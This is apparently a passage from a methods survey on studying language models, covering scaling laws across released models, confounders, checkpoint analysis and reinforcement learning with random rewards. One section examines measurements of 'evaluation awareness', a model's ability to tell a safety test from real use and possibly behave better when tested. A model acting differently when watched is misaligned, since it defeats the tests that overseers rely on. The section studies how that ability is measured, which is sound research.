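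Across five pairs of base and instruct models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the late layers added an average of 0.76 logits when combined with the base model's early layers and 2.44 when combined with the instruct model's. The difference, C, averaged 1.68 and was positive for every pair. Someone who patched only the instruct model might conclude that its late layers produce the new behaviour on their own, when most of their effect depends on changes in the early layers.

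Other kinds of post-training gave a different result. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits on mathematics prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. These models differ in data, training method and amount of training, so Zhou treats the comparison as evidence that post-trained models vary, not as an explanation of why.

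To isolate one cause, Zhou then fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B to give identical answers to different instructions. One version learned to respond to ordinary requests for formats such as JSON, and the other to meaningless codes for the same formats. With the codes, C was 5.56 logits higher for Qwen and 4.18 higher for Llama, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs. Two models can therefore learn to give the same answers but divide the computation differently between their layers.

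The Tulu models, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, include checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. C was fairly small after supervised fine-tuning and reached 2.20 in the final model. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, Meta released only the base and final models, so the same measurement gives the total change from post-training but not how each stage contributed.

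## Comparing many released models instead of training new ones

The cleanest way to learn how extra code in the pretraining data affects a model is to train the model with and without it, several times each. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the quantity that such an experiment measures as

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

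for one particular training recipe, which includes the architecture, the data and every other setting. Few researchers can afford to pretrain even one 7-billion-parameter model. A cheaper approach treats each released model as one observation and looks for patterns across dozens of them. Developers have already paid for the training, so the researcher only has to run the models. The weakness is that nobody assigned the recipes at random, and models that differ in one respect usually differ in many others.

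### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training computation. Developers usually fit one by training the same design at several sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead fits scaling laws to about 100 public models. Its main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families.

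They took each model's scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, and used principal component analysis to condense them into a few components, S. Each is a weighted sum of the eight scores, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation that the previous components miss. The first component, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second is weighted towards mathematics and code, and the third mainly towards programming. Together, the three captured about 97%.

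Next, they related these capabilities to training computation, C, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. For model m in family f,

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns computation into capability. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. The last step predicts the score Y on some other task:

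Y_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The second formula has no f in it, so two models with the same capabilities get the same predicted score even if they belong to different families. This assumption lets the method pool all the families.

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, were ones that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the ability to do them seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. For arithmetic, the team lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that computation because too many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect. Predictions from capabilities had much smaller errors than predictions from computation alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024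 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, and this check is better evidence than the original test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the newer models.

However, the method predicts a large model's score on one test from that model's own scores on the eight benchmarks, so it can't predict the score of a model that nobody has trained.

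Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, addressed this limit. They also objected that a family with three to five models has too few to estimate its own slope and intercept reliably, and that computation alone hides the difference between a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer. Their formula for a skill is

skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

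where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only α_f differs between families, so one small model is enough to estimate it, and the formula can then predict a larger sibling. In tests on 12 benchmarks, its errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. It also suggested that reasoning depends mainly on size, while knowledge depends on both size and tokens. The price is the assumption that every family gains equally from extra parameters.

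Later work also found that the 2024 method needs a nearly complete table of scores, while public tables are mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 76.7% of the entries missing, and its own method predicted the missing scores better than the 2024 method did. It still recommends the 2024 method for predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone. *AI Cartography* (2026) supports the idea of a general factor, which rose more steadily with model size than any specific ability did, so a better score on a mathematics test may mostly reflect general improvement.

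### When the trend reverses within each family

Suppose a researcher measures how often nine models resist a user's false claim. (The numbers are invented.)

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Claims resisted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1, 2 | 50%, 48%, 46% |
| B | 4, 8, 16 | 62%, 60%, 58% |
| C | 32, 64, 128 | 74%, 72%, 70% |

Across all nine models, the rate rises by 3.4 points for each doubling of size, with a correlation of 0.88, but within every family it falls by 2 points per doubling. The developers of the larger families might have used better post-training data, which would raise the rate for every model in those families and hide the decline. A regression with a separate intercept for each family would recover the 2-point decline.

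Even the −2 might not be the effect of size, because other things change with size within a family. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B, for example, also compares a distilled model with one that went through reinforcement learning. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, so training computation rises in exact proportion to size, and comparing the models can't separate the two effects. Pythia is much better for studying size, since EleutherAI trained every size on the same data in the same order.

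Release date is another confounder. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with the regression

accuracy = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where r is the score from guessing, c is the log computation at which scores start to rise above it, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. For the same computation, newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. This looks like evidence of better architectures or training methods.

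The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same multiple-choice or mathematics examples. Afterwards, θ was small and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a gap much like the original. The newer models' lead therefore seems to come mostly from earlier practice on test-like tasks, which isn't the same as memorising the test questions. König and colleagues caution that scores after fine-tuning measure how well a model adapts to a task, not what it gained from pretraining alone.

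### Why 77 models are fewer than 77 observations

Models that share data, a developer or an ancestor tend to make the same mistakes. If two models choose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.2 vision model and a related Llama 3.1 model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, although neither company had announced any connection. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

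The usual formula for clustered data gives a rough idea of the cost. For n models in families of m, with a correlation ρ between members of the same family,

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 77 models fall into 21 families, so m, the average number of models per family, is 3.7. If ρ, the correlation within families, were 0.8, the models would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones about the effects of anything a whole family shares, such as its tokenizer or data mix. Comparisons of size lose less information, because size varies within families.

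Researchers can allow for this by clustering standard errors by family, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or by leaving out a whole family when testing predictions. Ruan and colleagues' main test split the models by computation, so some of the 30 test models came from the same families as smaller models among the other 47. The split is a fair test of predictions for larger models, but it gives weaker evidence about predictions for an unfamiliar family.

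Model family names don't reveal every relationship between models. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from outputs alone, treating prompts like genes and the models' continuations like variants of those genes, and it recovered known families correctly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the first few characters of a chat model's reply are often a stock opening. Some apparent relatives may therefore share only a style of reply.

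### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Comparisons across released models also depend on measuring each one fairly. A dispute over "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how badly such measurements can go wrong. This ability matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it rises with size along a power law, across 15 models from four families with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction from prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest deployment. They then measured how well this direction separated 400 other prompts, and scored each model by its best layer:

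score = largest value of |AUC − 0.5| over all layers

The paper's evidence for a trend within families is thin. It lists only ten of its 15 models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. It is unclear what the other five are. The paper also leaves the Qwen models out of its main analysis, citing unusual results and reports of contamination. Those models don't show the rise in the appendix, so leaving them out makes the trend look more general than it is.

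Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again, testing six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, but went up and down across the Qwen sizes. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest AUC, 0.873. Across the 11 models, these figures give a correlation of about −0.55 between AUC and the logarithm of size, with p about 0.08 even if the models were independent. Within Qwen2.5, the correlation is only −0.12. These results are therefore evidence that AUC doesn't always rise with size, but weaker evidence that it generally falls.

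*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) showed that the same study could produce either result, depending on the prompts used to build the direction. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of deployment, and placed each of the 36 pairs around identical task text. The table shows scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5 when only the deployment description changes.

| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
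|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| An API serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four points can easily give an extreme correlation by chance, so Noël recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The two sets of slopes agreed closely (0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples), so the wording was changing the trend in a repeatable way. Correlations of both signs also appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although 83% were positive in OLMo-2.

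Consistent differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much more came from models responding differently to different wordings, so adding test questions would hardly help. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine or ten pairs of descriptions, generously assuming that the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

The 400 scoring prompts are also flawed, because those labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions and those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the scores Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models.

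Noël's verdict on the two studies is mixed. The 2025 trend still holds after the one correction Noël could apply, which allows for the choice of the best layer and lowers the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. The trend hasn't been checked with the shuffled-label test, which would require running all 15 models again. Manek's other main claim, that the best layer moves earlier in larger models, is less secure because resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of a model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Noël also found two released score files whose rows and columns seem to be swapped relative to the others, and the sign of a published trend depends on which layout is right.

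Noël designed the set of descriptions, so 21 out of 36 isn't an estimate of how often other researchers would find a rise. But the results do show that neither study has established how evaluation awareness changes with size, and adding more models wouldn't necessarily settle it. When Noël added the SmolLM2 family, a measure of how reliably the test compares families rose from 0.00002 to 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the increase may come from size, much as in the invented example, and Noël rightly declined to use the higher figure.

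### From prediction to cause

A comparison of released models can support a prediction without explaining why it holds. If newer models do better partly because developers train them on tasks similar to those in the test, release date will keep predicting scores for as long as developers do this, but the prediction will fail when the practice changes. The comparison is also not evidence that a newer architecture would help someone who trains on different data.

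Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, show how to go from finding an association to testing its cause. They recorded the architecture and training data of 92 base models and used these details to predict the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding the details to model size and token count reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%. The true reduction is probably a little smaller, because they apparently chose the details that reduced the error on the same 92 models. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their data did better at programming but worse on several language tests. Models whose output resembled web text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

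These patterns could come from other differences between the developers, so the team trained its own models with 460 million parameters and varied only the data mix. The results mostly matched the patterns, except that a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better on the team's TruthfulQA measure than one trained on 30%.

The same division applies to most questions about small models. Comparing released models can show that larger models in a stated set score higher, or help predict a similar model's score. If the measurement is sound, a single model family can also disprove a claim that something always rises with size. Showing that size, code or distillation caused a difference requires training runs in which only that factor changes, or strong outside evidence that nothing else relevant differed. Small training runs establish a cause only at their own scale. König and colleagues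 note that conclusions about data can reverse when other training settings change, and that only larger runs can show whether a result carries over to larger models.

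## What the finished model cannot show about its training

Researchers can measure how a change in training affects a model by training versions with and without the change and comparing them. Someone who studies only a finished Qwen or Llama model can't make that comparison, and the final weights are often not enough to reconstruct how the model was trained.

### Two runs with the same ending

A measurement on the final checkpoint depends only on the final weights and the prompts. Different training histories can produce models that are alike in every respect a researcher measures, so such a measurement can't establish by itself when or why structures arose, or in what order.

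A hypothetical model has two weights, one for skill A and one for skill B. Both start at 0, and a weight of 1 means perfect skill. Each training step on a skill closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so n steps bring its weight to 1 − (½)ⁿ. Run 1 spends ten steps on A and then ten on B, and run 2 reverses the order.

| | Run 1 (A, B) | Run 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Step 10 | 0.999, 0 | 0, 0.999 |
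| Step 20 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.999, 0.999 |

The two training runs produce identical final files, so every probe, patch and ablation gives the same result on both. A single checkpoint from step 10 would be enough to distinguish the runs.

The final weights also may not show why the model learned a skill. Suppose that learning skill B depends on having skill A, so that each step on B closes a fraction a/2 of the gap between B's weight and 1, where a is A's weight. After 20 steps on both skills, both weights are within 0.00001 of 1. Setting a to 0 in the finished model leaves B intact, which suggests that the skills are unrelated, even though the model would never have learned B if a had stayed at 0 throughout training.

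Real training runs never end in exactly the same weights, and some of the differences reflect how each model was trained. The probes that distinguished facts introduced early in Llama-3.2-1B's training from those introduced late relied on such differences. However, fitting the probes required labels from a known training order, which outsiders don't have for a released model.

### Leftovers from early training

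Naomi Saphra's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, gave a name to methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. A structure in a trained network may have lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may have mattered only because something else needed it to develop, or it may be a side effect that never did anything.

In Saphra's own research, her coauthors had trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. The finished models were consistent with two explanations: runs might have become trapped in different regions, or one cluster might have consisted of slow runs that would eventually have joined the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, which supports the first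 explanation, although some models did move to the better cluster.

The clearest known case of a feature left over from training comes from image classifiers. Many contain class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) reports that these neurons appear in the first few passes through the training data and then recede quickly, though not completely. Disabling individual neurons showed that the network depended on them early on. Training went well only if selective neurons were present during this period, and suppressing them later had little effect on final accuracy. Ablating these neurons in the finished network could show that it doesn't need them now, but not that it needed them early in training.

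Other accounts of this work are less precise. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance. In a 2026 position paper, Biderman, Saphra and colleagues describe selectivity as a side effect of training. Ranadive's results suggest that it is closer to scaffolding, useful for only part of training, because the effect of suppressing it depended on when it was suppressed. Those results come from image classifiers, so they are evidence that leftovers can exist, but not that they are common in Qwen or Llama.

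The most studied structure in language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Zorvak Lim", an induction head helps the model continue a later "Zorvak" with "Lim". Biderman and colleagues consider these heads a success for the study of training, because researchers saw them form abruptly, just as models got better at using information in the prompt. Later work complicated this link by showing that a model relies less on induction heads for a task as it memorises how to do that task in its weights.

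*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed individual heads through training and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as translating into French. Many of the strongest function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and gradually changed, while no heads changed in the other direction. Someone with only the final checkpoint could identify both kinds of head but would have no reason to suspect that one had developed from the other. Finding out whether the induction stage was necessary would take an experiment that prevents it.

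### Attention heads that follow grammar

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra discusses conflicting evidence from finished models about whether certain attention heads in BERT help it with grammar. BERT is an older type of language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. The heads in question link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

| Evidence | From finished models | From training |
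|---|---|---|
| Observation | some heads follow grammatical links | these heads appear abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammar scores jump soon afterwards |
| Comparison across models | no clear relation in 25 models trained from different seeds | – |
| Intervention | removing these heads does more damage than removing others | suppressing them keeps grammar scores low, and encouraging them brings the jump forward |

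The comparison of 25 models could easily have led someone to dismiss these heads. With so few models, a correlation must be about 0.4 or more to be statistically significant, and Saphra notes that changing the seed may not vary the heads enough to affect behaviour.

If removing the heads from a finished model harms it, that is only weak evidence that they help produce the answer. For example, an old head might add 5 to some number in the residual stream and a later head might subtract 5. Together they contribute nothing to the answer, but removing one leaves an error of 5 that can disrupt all later computations. The training interventions are more convincing because changing when the heads formed also changed when grammatical ability jumped. Neither encouraging nor suppressing these heads throughout training improved the model's long-term performance, but suppressing them briefly at the start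 did.

### Claims that need no history

In her 2023 essay, Saphra accepts that studies of finished models can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information remains accessible in the model. She also accepts that causal claims need interventions, not just observations of training.

Biderman and colleagues go further and argue that a science of AI has to explain and predict what training produces. They accept that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes work, but argue that these are not enough because they give little warning of failures and limited guidance at the next scale. They also reject the view that neural networks are too complex or too random for theory, since thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and scaling laws already predict a model's loss before training. Finally, they object to the idea that automated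 research will make human understanding unnecessary, because it could produce better models whose failures remain just as poorly understood.

The fourth objection is that safety work can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that recurring problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) come from the habit of fixing models after training. This is their weakest reply, since nobody has shown that a better understanding of training would have prevented jailbreaks. They acknowledge how much is still unknown. For example, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise without first training it.

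Much of this disagreement is about what research should aim for. Someone who needs to know whether Qwen3-8B refuses a harmful request can test the finished model and ignore its training history. In their survey, Barez and colleagues, including both Saphra and Biderman, list the study of how models learn as one of six approaches to interpretability, each with its own trade-offs.

### The same score, but different potential

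A model's current score may be a poor predictor of how it would respond to further training. Anyone who has the final weights can find out by training the model further, but they cannot use those weights to replay its past training.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, call this property reachability, meaning how far and how readily a model can improve from its present state under stated limits on training. For a starting checkpoint θ₀ and a training budget B,

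Reach(θ₀, B) = max over allowed procedures P of E[score after training θ₀ with P]

E is the average over the random choices made during training. The value depends on the task, the budget and the allowed procedures, so a model has no single reachability value.

The team tested 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each run lasted 500 steps of reinforcement learning with LoRA, and at each step the model wrote four answers to one question. A program rewarded correct answers in some runs, while a coin toss decided each reward in others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

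| Training so far | Before | Correct rewards, range of 4 runs | Random rewards, range of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 16.5 to 55 | 1.5 to 4 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 61.5 to 90.5 | 2 to 13 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 98.5 to 100 | 2.5 to 77.5 |

The model solved 3.5% of the test problems at both 462 and 839 billion tokens, but the best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The averages were 5.3% and 31.1%, and these estimate reachability, as defined above, better than the best runs do. All four runs from the later checkpoint beat all four from the earlier one, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low because this pair of checkpoints was chosen after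 the results were known.

The current score can even be misleading about how much a model will gain from training with rewards. At the end of pretraining, the model scored lower than it had after about an eighth of the data, yet it gained far more from correct rewards.

Such differences may be detectable without training. The 3.5% is a greedy score, based on one answer per question, and Mao and colleagues note that they didn't match the checkpoints' full range of sampled answers. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards learns from a group of four answers only if some are right and others wrong. If one checkpoint gets 1% of its sampled answers right and another gets 5% (invented figures), about 4% of the first checkpoint's groups and 19% of the second's are mixed, which gives about 20 and 93 useful groups over 500 steps. Sampling many answers from each frozen checkpoint, as for pass@k,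 would reveal this difference.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

It is strange that random rewards do anything at all. GRPO, the training method in these experiments, gives each answer an advantage:

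advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If a coin flip decides each reward, the opposite advantages are equally likely, so the raw updates average to zero over many runs. They don't cancel within a single run, so the model can still drift a long way. Where it can drift depends on the answers it tends to write.

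One explanation for Qwen's gains is clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can usefully push a token's probability. Supporters of this explanation argue that clipping favours what the model already finds likely, such as the code-like reasoning that Qwen often uses for mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the model's strength instead, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised test answers.

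The OLMo experiments suggest that clipping is not a complete explanation. In the main experiments, only about 0.24% of steps contained a token whose probability had moved far enough for clipping to matter. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no step did, but some runs with random rewards still improved.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either, because some runs improved on newly generated problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem and the question-and-answer layout. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 44% and ended between 0% and 91.5%, gaining more than ten points in four of eight runs. With random tokens alone, it stayed between 43% and 51%. Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.5% and reached 64% in one run with the instruction, but its average fell to 16.6%.

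These results don't flatly contradict Wu and colleagues, who found training with random rewards unstable on new arithmetic problems. Most of the OLMo runs with random rewards failed too. Of 96 such runs during mid-training, 15 ended at 50% or higher, and the average result exceeded the starting score by more than ten points at only 3 of the 12 checkpoints. The new problems also came from the same templates as the training problems, and OLMo 2's mid-training data included similar material.

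Some of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers. The main grader accepted a correct number in several formats. When a stricter grader required the answer on the line specified in the prompt, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't teach the task the way labels can teach a probe. Picking the best of eight runs by test score does use some of that information. Averaging over all runs avoids this.

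### Identical answers and rewards, different checkpoints

If stronger models gain more only because they write better answers, two checkpoints trained on the same answers should gain about equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each frozen checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 questions, and coin tosses set the rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, starting from identical LoRA weights, and repeated the experiment 16 times. Within each comparison, the same wrong answers received rewards, so any consistent difference had to come from the checkpoint being trained.

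The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after training. The last column uses a second scoring rule, which ignores everything after the model starts a new question. These models often answered the test question and then generated another one, and the usual scoring program could extract a number from that added text instead of the answer.

| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Usual scoring | Ignoring invented questions |
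|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 → 3.1 | 41.5 → 28.8 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 → 18.0 | 14.5 → 38.4 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 → 5.4 | 41.5 → 21.2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 → 27.2 | 14.5 → 39.3 |

By the usual scoring, the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers, though a few very good runs, including one that reached 80%, account for much of the difference. With answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint gained more in only 6 of the 16 pairs. Only one of the six tests planned in advance remained significant after correction. It showed that, with these answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, but not that it improved more.

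The second scoring rule reverses the starting order. The pretraining checkpoint starts with the higher score and gets worse, while the mid-training checkpoint starts lower and improves. This makes it even clearer that the two respond differently to the same training, but the results no longer fit the simple explanation that the stronger model gains more. The team hasn't validated this rule and uses it only as a check. If the checkpoints that scored 3.5% also lost marks for inventing questions, their equal scores may have hidden an existing difference in arithmetic ability.

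The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the starting model matters beyond the answers it writes, but doesn't identify what in the model makes the difference. It also doesn't directly test the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which concerns models that learn from their own fresh answers.

### Repeating the measurement during training

A claim about how a structure arose needs evidence from training. For small models, researchers can often get it as follows.

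1. Write down what the explanation predicts. If a certain head supplies the capitals of countries, the head and the ability should appear at about the same time.
2. Repeat the measurement, with the same prompts and controls, on checkpoints of an open model such as Pythia, OLMo or SmolLM2. Include early ones, because much of the structure forms there.
3. Repeat it on training runs with other random seeds.
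4. If the claim is about a cause, train small models that differ only in the suspected cause, again with several seeds.
5. Return to the Qwen or Llama model and check whether its final weights show what the explanation predicts.

Repeating a measurement on earlier checkpoints is often easy. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, and a frozen measurement needs no further training. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a website that applies the logit lens across checkpoints. It includes results from 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, was not the top prediction for most of the period from step 12,000 to 56,000, and was the top prediction again at the end of training. It ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Someone who compared only step 8,000 with the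 final model would conclude that the model had learned the fact and kept it.

When measurement error changes between checkpoints, researchers can mistake it for a change in the model. For example, when Okada and colleagues stored Pythia-70M in a simple 8-bit format, its top predictions at the last layer matched the full-precision ones 88% of the time at step 8,000 but only 52% at the end of training.

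Xu and colleagues found that feature directions in Pythia kept changing after the features had taken on a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. A probe fitted to the final checkpoint may therefore fail on an earlier one that contains the same information in another direction. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this. Xu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder, so the later ones need less than a twentieth of the usual number of training steps.

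Several training runs with different seeds are necessary because one run may be unusual. A pattern that appears in three runs out of three might still occur in as few as 37% of all runs (the 95% lower limit). Comparing seeds also helps to show how specific a claim should be. Biderman and colleagues cite work that found the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses in different layers in different runs. A claim about what such heads do could therefore hold for many models, even if a claim about a particular head in layer 8 may hold for only one. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still.

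### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller finished model

A checkpoint saved at 20 billion tokens, midway through a longer run, is not equivalent to a model trained on only 20 billion tokens. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, towards the end of a run. The shorter run includes this phase, but the checkpoint was saved before it.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared models from complete training runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, after giving all four models the same fine-tuning. At 20 billion tokens, the complete-run model solved 17.9% of the easiest problems in the MATH test within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 11.4%. At 40 billion tokens, the figures were 18.0% and 9.4%. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints were only about 0.3 points behind on multiple-choice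 tests, so the gap was easy to miss.

A sudden improvement near the end of a run may therefore come from the falling learning rate rather than the data the model saw then. Checkpoints are still useful for tracking one run over time, but they are not equivalent to finished models trained on less data.

Controlled training can separate changes that happen together in a released model. OLMo 2's mid-training introduced both new data, including mathematics problems, and a different learning-rate schedule, so its checkpoints can't show which of these made the model respond differently to random rewards. Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. In some experiments, they varied how much mathematical text a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on between pretraining and fine-tuning. Without any of this text, reinforcement learning sometimes left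 the model worse than fine-tuning alone had, and the benefit of reinforcement learning grew with the amount of text. This suggests that such text prepares a model to learn from correct rewards, although the models given more of it also had more training. The experiments didn't use random rewards or models larger than 4 billion parameters.

### Carrying a result over to Qwen or Llama

Results from open training runs may not hold for other models. Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, while Qwen3 saw about 36 trillion, and Qwen3-1.7B then learned from larger models. A structure that appears a tenth of the way through Pythia's training could appear at a very different point in Qwen's, or not at all.

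Even open models begin to benefit from training with rewards at different stages. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B began to gain from random rewards at the start of mid-training, OLMo-3 7B showed large gains only late in that phase, and SmolLM2-1.7B showed none at any of the four checkpoints tested. The timing also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to at most 97.5% on looking up invented facts in the prompt, but at most 8.5% on arithmetic.

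A result about training is more likely to carry over to a finished Qwen or Llama model if it recurs in several open families with different data and predicts something a researcher can check in the finished model. Suppose induction heads formed before function-vector heads in every open model tested. Finding both kinds in Qwen3-1.7B would be consistent with the same order there, but they could also have formed in another way.

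A controlled experiment could test whether training on repetitive answers causes loops like those in Qwen3.5-0.8B. A researcher could train two copies of a small open model on a larger model's answers, leaving the repetitive answers out for the second copy. If only the first copy looped, this would show that such training can cause loops. Only Alibaba's checkpoints and records could show whether it did so in Qwen.
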